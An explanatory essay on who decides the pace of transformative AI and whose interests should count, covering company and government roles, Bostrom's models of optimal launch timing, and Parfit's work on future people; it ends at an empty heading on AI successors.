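# Whose Interests Should Shape Decisions About Transformative AI, and Who Should Decide

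## The decisions at issue and who makes them now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability, is the extreme case. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build such systems. A small number of people in those companies and in a few governments decide how fast the work goes and how much risk everyone else faces. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people, including him and Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, were making these decisions (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply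 uncomfortable’*).

News coverage more often uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. This definition concerns ability, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so a system could meet OpenAI's definition while hospitals, courts and farms carried on for years much as before. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People were already deciding what to build next, whether or not AGI had arrived.

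### Four decisions and who holds them

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which Amodei said that power in the AI industry gathered in a few hands "almost overnight, almost by accident". That power is mostly the power to decide when to train and release a system, what chance of catastrophe to accept, whose values the system follows, and how to share the gains.

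Companies still largely decide for themselves when to train their models. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies presented these decisions as their own choices, though Amodei was still asking Congress at the time to give the government the power to halt development.

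Within a company, the chief executive and the board have the final say, and investors have less influence than their money might suggest. Anthropic sold shares to the public in mid-November, but its seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Staff have few votes but considerable informal influence, because the companies compete hard to hire them. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading developers signed an open letter about being able to slow the pace of development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

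The American government is now involved in decisions about release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. Tom's Hardware reported that the order gives the agencies up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and directs three of them to build a classified test to determine which models it covers. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quoted a clause saying that the order must not be read as creating a mandatory licence.

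The administration may have gone further in practice than the text does. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Anonymous sources and an official denial are thin evidence of how much control the White House has. Outsiders, including the voters to whom the White House answers, cannot settle the question while the framework stays secret.

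State governments make a smaller share of these decisions. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state carries it out will matter across the United States and abroad.

American federal law sets no limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe, so whoever decides to go ahead also decides how much risk is acceptable. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In September he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and added that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was writing in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who was leaving because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios set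 these remarks beside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that "We can't pause", because China would not. A government that declines to stop the work is also making a decision about risk, and Bessent's reason makes the American decision depend partly on what China is expected to do.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes an explicit limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and government would enforce a maximum, for example less than 1 per cent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) per month. A developer that stayed at that ceiling for a year would run a total risk of about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), roughly what Hubinger gave as his lower bound for a decade. The group offered the figure as an illustration and warned that the scheme would be hard to run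 well, but the example shows how much depends on who sets the limit and over what period. At present the companies decide how much risk to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and promised that Anthropic would stop if Anthropic itself came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A few employees decide, day to day, whose values a system follows. Amanda Askell, one of Anthropic's in-house philosophers, tries to teach Claude ethics and good character. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, she said she feels it as "a personal failing" when Claude behaves in ways she considers bad. The remark is conscientious, but it also makes her own judgment the standard for a system that around 300,000 businesses were using by late 2025.

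The gains go first to the companies' owners. Angelo cites an estimate that record AI investment added $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Legislatures can change the split through taxes, and owners can change it by giving money away. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, partly because they worry about what such fortunes do to a society. If they keep the pledge, they will still choose where the money goes, unlike taxpayers.

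### Whose interests, whose say, and who is in the room

Suppose a town's school board meets to decide whether to close a small primary school. The decision affects the pupils, the children who would have started there later, the parents, the teachers and the man who runs the shop across the road. They are all stakeholders, meaning people whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they have a say in it. Having a say means having some power over the decision. The adults who elect the board, including those without children, have a little of that power, while the pupils have none. Only seven board members, an official with a budget and a dozen parents who could arrange childcare attend the meeting.

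These groups overlap, but they need not match. A guardian can manage a child's inheritance faithfully for years, taking full account of the child's interests without giving the child a say. A freely elected parliament can dam a river and leave the farmers across the border without water. Its procedures may be faultless and every citizen may have had a vote, but the farmers, who lose the most, had no vote and nobody weighed their losses.

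Both patterns already appear in AI. In its prospectus, quoted by Financial Express, Anthropic told investors that it balances stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Those people have no vote at the company. Like the child with a guardian, they depend on someone else to look after their interests well. The American government's role in choosing who gets early access to powerful models is more like the case of the dam. Some of these models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so a hospital in another country has a strong interest in who can use them first. The hospital has no vote in American elections, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments at all.

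The group making these decisions can be very small. In early October 2026, before the share sale, Anthropic's board had one empty seat and six members, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. An official or employee can also attend and be heard without having a vote.

Cooper's question on *60 Minutes* was about having a say. If Amodei had answered that Anthropic works for the benefit of humanity, he would have addressed whose interests count and left Cooper's question unanswered. The two questions are easily confused, including in the companies' own proposals. Altman and Brockman wrote that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", which, read strictly, gives society a say. Yet the standards they propose would come from agreement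 among developers, with no particular role for governments, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observed. Those developers might weigh everyone's interests with great care, but society would not have answered the question. In an essay published the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei calls for a law instead.

The phrase "stakeholder selection" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean choosing whose interests to count, or choosing whom to consult or give a vote. A company that surveys ten thousand users has chosen whom to consult, but it may still ignore their answers.

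### When a group resembles the people it decides for

People who object to the present arrangement often say that the decision-makers are unrepresentative. A group's representativeness is how closely it resembles the population it decides for, either in traits such as age, sex, income and nationality (descriptive representativeness) or in opinions (substantive representativeness).

The school board could match the town descriptively without matching it substantively, or the reverse. Seven retired men with no children at the school are a poor descriptive match for the town's parents, but they are a good substantive match if about the same share of them as of the parents want to keep the school open. A board with exactly the town's mix of ages and incomes might be a poor substantive match if its members had spent six months with the budget official and come to see closure as inevitable, when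 most of the town does not. People tend to assume that a descriptive match will bring a substantive one, and sometimes it does.

Measuring how representative decision-makers are also requires choosing a population to compare them with. An AI company's leadership might resemble its customers fairly well, Americans less well, and the world's population hardly at all. No group of living adults can include anyone born in 2100. So anyone who calls a group representative has already taken a position on whom the decision is for. Once the population is chosen, it is an empirical question how far today's decision-makers differ from it, and a separate one whether different people would make different decisions.

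### The positions

The dispute over whose interests count has two main sides. The person-affecting view is that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, which in this debate means someone who already exists. The impersonal view is that the good of possible future people also counts, including people who will exist only if certain decisions are made today. Some who hold this view would also count other kinds of beings.

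Positions on who should decide vary more. Some would leave the decisions with the developers, who know the technology best, while others want elected governments to take over because voters can remove a government. Supporters of the all-affected principle hold that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, perhaps through a mini-public. This is a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lot to mirror the population, who study a question and give a judgment. Others argue that decision-makers need skin in the game, meaning personal exposure to the good and bad results, and in particular a stake in the lives of future generations. Still others would appoint a proxy representative, a person or office that speaks for those who cannot speak for themselves, such as people not yet born.

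## The case for counting only people alive today

A couple who decide not to have a third child do not wrong that child, because the child never exists. The person-affecting view applies the same reasoning to whole populations. If a future century never happens, the people who would have lived in it are not victims. Someone who dies in a catastrophe next year is a victim, and so is someone who dies of cancer shortly before a cure arrives. On this view, a decision about transformative AI should be judged by how it affects the roughly eight billion people already alive.

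In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates what this implies for the pace of AI development. In 2003 he had shown that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. His new working paper instead leaves out future people, along with matters he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the paper's abstract in February (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

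The paper assumes the person-affecting view without arguing for it. Replying to readers, Bostrom said he would not defend it as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated ethics, and he wants to know what that component implies.

### A risky operation

Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette that people who want to stop AI development often make. A healthy person who plays Russian roulette risks death for nothing, but Bostrom argues that humanity is not healthy. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and most people now alive will die within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient may live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up.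 The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health.

His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and someone who faced that rate for ever would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

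(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

The limit is so high because the possible gain in years of life is so large. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 a person could otherwise expect. If superintelligence instead added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to treat, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to two thirds.

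Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet reversed ageing in a human, so the increase from 33 to 97 per cent depends on a forecast about medicine.

### How long to wait

A developer can postpone launching an AI system while researchers make it safer, much as a patient can postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. But people go on dying during the delay. In his next model, Bostrom weighs those deaths against the added safety.

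It uses four quantities. The yearly death rate today is m₀, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The rate after a successful launch is m₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe from launching today is p₀, and safety work shrinks it at a rate r, so that after t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt). If the launch comes at time t, a person alive today can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

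more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest when the launch comes at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Rough arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by two percentage points. The two effects almost cancel, and the exact formula gives a delay of about eight months. If the risk is 50 per cent,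 a year of research lowers it by five points, while deaths during that year lower the chance of survival by little more than one. Waiting is clearly better, and it stays better for about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 19 per cent.

Slower research does not always mean a longer wait. If each year's work removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk, someone facing a 50 per cent risk would do best to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. If each year's work removed half, four years would be enough. The longest delays occur when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still worth waiting for.

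Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives. They may care less about a year simply because it is further away, which he represents with a 3 per cent annual discount rate. They may expect life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. Most also dislike gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The delays below follow from the formulas in his appendices, assuming research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each column after the first two keeps the features already added.

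| Risk if launched today | Life-years only | Adding 3% discounting | Adding life twice as good after launch | Adding aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait before launch when the only benefit is extra years of life, because most of those years are centuries away. When life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But with these settings, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 per cent, because a short wait would improve the odds of reaching it.

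None of these adjustments changes the delays by more than a few years. The assumption about medicine matters far more, but only if the gain in lifespan is smaller than assumed. If a successful launch abolished death, the delay at a starting risk of 20 per cent, counting life-years only, would shrink from eight months to about five. If a launch added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give a delay of nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent. A reader who doubts that superintelligence would bring very long lives can therefore accept Bostrom's ethics and mathematics and still favour a long delay.

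### Moving fast, then pausing

In the models so far, a launch is possible on any day and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then separates the time before a system capable of superintelligence exists from any deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. Before the system exists, safety researchers have to work on its predecessors and guess at its design, but afterwards they can test the system itself in a confined setting and use its abilities to help make it safe. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, slower progress for about a year, and much less after that.

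If he is right, pausing for a month just after the system is built improves safety more than pausing for a month at any other time. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period of rapid safety gains sooner. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also argues against fixing the length of the pause in advance. In another model, researchers test the system at intervals, and the chance that it fails a test equals its true risk at that moment. It is hard to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk this way, but a system with an 80 per cent risk will fail repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. He notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing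 and able to let the results change their decision.

A pause could also go wrong in many ways. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Work could move to less careful developers or to military programmes exempt from the rules, and a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause only while it is ahead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up and needs no new enforcement agency. He thinks a pause does most good between a system's completion and its release, but Anthropic's November delay came before training.

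A lead of a few months is too short for a two-year pause. A pause longer than the lead would require rivals to stop as well, and Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors. He doesn't recommend any policy, arguing that nobody controls the timing and that attempts to change it have effects of their own.

### Why the old, the sick and the poor should be in more of a hurry

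Remaining lifespans vary widely around the average of 40 years. In Bostrom's formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk has fallen to 13 per cent. People who are poor or miserable also have reason to accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

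"Should" here refers to narrow self-interest. He does not predict that these groups will ask for an early launch. They may disagree about how dangerous the technology is, or care about other people's prospects, as grandparents care about their grandchildren's.

Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this does not give their citizens more years ahead or more reason to wait, because they also die younger. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap is smaller when comparing the years that people of all ages have left, but it remains.

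Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a position called prioritarianism. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but prioritarians think the poor person has the stronger claim even when both would benefit equally. Applying this view to AI moves the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor would count for more.

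That result depends on who counts as badly off. An 85-year-old has few years left but has already had many. If having had few years makes a person worse off, the young deserve the extra weight, and they gain from waiting. Bostrom rejects this with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less.

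The idea that a life is more or less complete at about 70 is harder for Bostrom to answer. On that view, an early launch could deprive the young of a normal life and would offer the old little they still need, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little at 85 because they usually come with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence would supposedly cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in a hypothetical trade for excellent health.

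The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show whose claim should come first when one policy endangers the young and another lets the old die. Medical ethicists who hold the "fair innings" view can agree that a year is worth as much at 85 as at 25 and still put the 25-year-old first, because the older person has already had a normal lifespan. Bostrom mentions this view in a note but argues instead against the claim that late years have little value. Anyone who accepts the fair innings view has reason to resist the extra weight he would give to the old.

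This weighting concerns whose interests count, not who has a say. Bostrom touches on power when he considers how a pause might never end. If the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, each group may have good personal reasons to put it off for decades, and their successors may do the same.

### A ten-year delay in numbers

A simple example shows how sharply these interests can conflict. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety work would cut the risk to 15 per cent. The example covers only a person's chance of being alive after a safe launch, and leaves out the quality of life, the years lived while waiting and everyone not yet born.

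If the launch happens now, everybody has the same 0.80 chance of reaching the new world. If it happens in ten years, the chance of a safe launch is 0.85, but a person must first live that long. Someone with a death rate of 6 per cent a year, which is typical of people in their eighties, has a 0.55 chance of surviving the decade if the rate is applied continuously, as in Bostrom's models. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.85 gives a 0.47 chance of reaching the new world, so this person does much better if the launch happens now. Someone with a death rate of 0.1 per cent a year has a 0.99 chance of surviving the decade and a 0.84 chance of reaching the new world, so waiting is slightly better for them.

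The two choices are equally good when the chance of surviving the decade is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. That is an average death rate of 0.6 per cent a year.

Most people's yearly risk of death is below the break-even rate of 0.6 per cent. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and among healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries the yearly death rate is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent, about a tenth of the break-even rate. In most countries the death rate passes 0.6 per cent in middle age or somewhat later. The exact age differs by country and between men and women, and can be found from each country's life table, which shows how likely people are to die at each age. Some young people are also above the break-even rate, including the seriously ill and newborns in countries where many infants die.

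Launching today would bring an expected 6.56 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people safely through (8.2 × 0.80). At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. Of the remaining 7.58 billion, an expected 6.44 billion would come through safely (7.58 × 0.85). Launching now would therefore bring about 120 million more people through, even though most of the population would be better off waiting.

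Going ahead without waiting has the higher total because an old person has far more at stake. The old person, with a 6 per cent death rate, loses 33 percentage points by waiting, while a young person, with a 0.1 per cent rate, gains about four, so one old person outweighs eight young ones. If everyone voted in narrow self-interest, each person would count once and waiting would win. A planner who weighed everyone's interests equally could therefore reach the opposite decision from the voters.

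If ten years of work cut the risk to 13 per cent instead of 15, waiting would be better on the total as well. Nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence to within two percentage points, so the example cannot show which date is right. The conflict between old and young is more robust, because it requires only that the risk falls slowly and that death rates rise with age.

### Objections and replies

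Some critics accept the focus on living people but object to what the models leave out. One gap is the chance that medicine will slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer delay. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90 per cent, it might be best to wait 50 years, since most of them could expect to live that long. He calculates what would happen if death rates fell before the launch, but he never estimates how likely that is. When readers pressed him on alternatives, he said that progress against ageing had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That may be true, but without an estimate of that likelihood, the main results amount to a comparison between superintelligence and medicine that does not improve.

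The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, since they assume that a failed launch only kills people. A launch that left most people alive under the permanent control of a cruel ruler could be worse for them than dying, and worse still if technology kept them alive for centuries. Even a modest chance of such a future would lower the risk worth taking. On the person-affecting view, that chance ought to count in full, because the victims would be people alive now.

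In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole exercise, calling the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then say that he was only working out what one theory implies. The objection has some merit. Although philosophers often explore a view without endorsing it, and Bostrom's subtitle and abstract both state the restriction, his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating the condition. A hurried policymaker could easily read that as advice.

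Häggström also doubts that living people want what the models maximise. He guesses, without survey evidence, that an average person asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000 would be more likely to swear at the questioner than to name even 1 per cent. Häggström is 58, so by the models' measure he has more to gain from speed than most people alive. He still finds the case for speed abhorrent, partly because he cares about future generations.

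Other critics made the same point more generally. Existing people want their children to live happily, the world to go on after them, and to live in a world they understand. A model that counts only years and their quality leaves out these wishes, even though they belong to people alive today. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay, but concern for ageing parents counts against it. He thought AI might help people understand a world that already baffles most of them. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

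This last reply is a large concession, because if many living people want humanity to continue, extinction would thwart that desire as well as kill them, and a complete account of their interests would have to include this. The results describe what is best for people who care only about their own lives and the lives of others alive today.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Bostrom had already partly answered this in reply to other readers. He said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. Similarly, one can study how different choices would affect people without settling who should choose.

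That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy. A heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, and other patients can refuse, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. If people voted from narrow self-interest, Häggström's rule would block the launch in the ten-year illustration, even though launching gives the better total.

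The most uncomfortable objection draws on a note in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can stand for the share of humanity expected to die, as well as for the chance that everyone dies. Critics raised the case of a launch that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as for a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The first model therefore ranks the two launches equally and puts both ahead of never launching, although most people would call the certain killing monstrous.

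Bostrom replied that the first model identifies only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, and the lottery would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead.

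His first point is correct, and the acceptable risks in his later models are lower. But those models still score the two cases equally, because they add up each person's prospects separately, and each person faces the same odds either way. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. A launch certain to kill 32 per cent of humanity would score just as well in the model. The critics add that someone who gives even slight weight to future generations should think the gamble worse than the certain killing, since the survivors of a partial catastrophe could have descendants.

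## The case for counting future generations and other beings

On the impersonal view, the worst thing about human extinction may be the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. They could outnumber the present population many times over.

### Why a long delay can be cheap

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how many people that might be. He at first seems to argue for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second. That figure assumes the machinery around one star could carry out 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷.

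Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small part of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it, the same as the average loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore holds that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

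How much delay a reduction in risk is worth depends on how long the future would last. If humanity never left Earth and died out after a million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth roughly 10,000 years of delay. If humanity had only a thousand years left, the same reduction would be worth about ten years.

The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a life in a million years counts for as much as one today. Bostrom says the conclusion would still hold if later goods were discounted, but only if the discount were small. At a steady discount of 1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only one year of delay. Many utilitarians reject such discounting because a toothache in 2300 will hurt as much as one now.

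People who hold the person-affecting view face a conflict between safety and speed, which the 2003 paper described and Bostrom's 2026 paper modeled.

### Adding future people to the ten-year example

In the earlier example, a ten-year wait cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, but launching now still brought roughly 117 million more living people through safely.

Counting the people who will be born only if the launch goes well strengthens the case for waiting. Waiting raises their chance of existing by five percentage points, so each 100 million of them adds five million expected lives in its favor. If each counts as much as a person alive today, the two sides balance at about 2.3 billion future people (117 million divided by 0.05), and waiting is better if there would be more.

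That is less than a third of the present population. At the current rate of roughly 130 million a year, births would reach that number in about 18 years, so the result doesn't depend on people settling other planets.

If ten years of work cut the risk by only one percentage point, from 20 to 19 per cent, justifying the wait would take about 42 billion future people. A cut of a tenth of a point would require nearly 500 billion. These numbers are large for one century but tiny compared with 10²³, so anyone who expects humanity to spread to other stars will favour waiting for almost any gain in safety.

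### The non-identity problem

All this assumes that it is good for more people to exist if their lives are worth living. The person-affecting view denies that, and Derek Parfit spent much of his career on the problems this causes. In his draft *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines a woman called Clare. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes no symptoms until it kills them at 40. If she waits two months, she will conceive a healthy child who will live to 80.

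Suppose that if Clare conceives now, her child will have a life worth living but die at 40, and that if she waits, she will have a different child who will live longer. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now is worse for nobody, because the child who dies at 40 would not have existed if she had waited. Parfit named the difficulty of explaining why her choice still seems wrong the non-identity problem.

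Whole societies face the same difficulty. Suppose a country chooses a cheap energy policy that warms the planet, and several centuries later the resulting floods and droughts kill many people. The policy also changed people's daily lives, including when they conceived their children, and over generations this produced an entirely different population. None of the victims would have existed without the policy. If nothing can be bad unless it is worse for someone, then the policy did no harm, a conclusion Parfit considers clearly false.

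The date of a superintelligence launch would change who is born in the same way. If a hasty launch left the world of 2200 poor and badly governed, its inhabitants could not complain that a careful launch would have been better for them, because after a careful launch they would never have been born. In a 2003 footnote, Bostrom used this fact to explain why a person-affecting view that officially covers everyone who will ever live in practice covers almost nobody except those who already exist.

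Some philosophers accept the awkward conclusion that Clare's choice is not wrong. David Boonin, for example, agrees that it makes things go much worse but compares it to keeping a small sum of money that could have saved a distant child, which many people regard as regrettable but permissible. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would harm nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw.

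This works well against Clare, who loses only two months by waiting. It does not settle the timing of AI, because about 620 million living people would die during a ten-year wait. Someone could condemn Clare and still think that existing people should come first when they would lose this much.

Another of Parfit's cases comes closer to what superintelligence is supposed to offer. Everyone discovers how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. They all choose the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. This outcome scores very well on the measure used in Bostrom's 2026 model, and it thwarts nobody's wishes, since everyone chose it. Parfit thinks it would be very much worse than a future in which humanity continued.

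Parfit's solution is that bringing someone into existence can benefit them if their life is good. Clare gives her first child a benefit of 40 years, but she could have given another child 80. Parfit calls this a "wide" person-affecting principle. Despite the name, it counts people who may never exist, so it belongs with the impersonal view in the dispute over AI.

### Three objections

The most direct objection is that merely possible people have no claims on anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that making existing people happier is good, but creating new happy people is morally neutral.

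Parfit replies with the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Creating Sam would plainly be bad, even though never existing would not have been better for him, since he would not have been there to benefit. If a life can be bad for someone without being worse than never existing, then a happy life can be good for someone without being better than never existing. Parfit accepts that it may matter more to avoid giving people grounds for complaint than to give them grounds for gratitude, but he regards this as a difference of degree.

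The reply makes it hard to justify giving possible people no weight, but it doesn't show how much weight they should get. Parfit describes a "two-tier" view, which gives their interests less weight than those of people whom a decision makes worse off. If each future person counted for a hundredth of a living one, the break-even number in the ten-year example would rise from 2.3 billion to about 230 billion. Only a long future would then still justify the wait.

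Other critics think the numbers, if used to set policy, could excuse almost any sacrifice of people alive today for a minute gain in safety. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. Häggström, who attacked Bostrom's recent case for speed, had earlier written that he was "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this claim literally.

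Moral rules against killing or coercing people would block the worst uses of such reasoning, and many people who care about the future accept such rules. Another option is to limit the weight given to future people directly. Suppose all future generations together count for no more than the 8.2 billion people now alive. In the ten-year example, waiting would then have to cut the risk by a little over three percentage points to be the better choice, compared with about six and a half if future people didn't count at all. Counting future people would still strengthen the case for caution, but it would no longer justify a ten-year wait for a tiny reduction in risk.

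A third worry is that nobody can predict the far future. Parfit himself says that we can usually ignore our effects on how many people will exist, because we cannot tell whether an action will raise or lower the number. Extinction is an exception because it would leave no later people. Bostrom's argument requires only that the lives of people in the far future would on the whole be worth having, not a forecast of how they will live in a million years.

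The argument for delay does depend on a near-term forecast that a delay would lower the risk. If a badly run pause raised the risk instead, the same vast number of future lives would count against the pause. Counting those lives makes even a small change in risk enormously important, but it doesn't show whether a given policy would raise or lower that risk.

### Would AI successors count?

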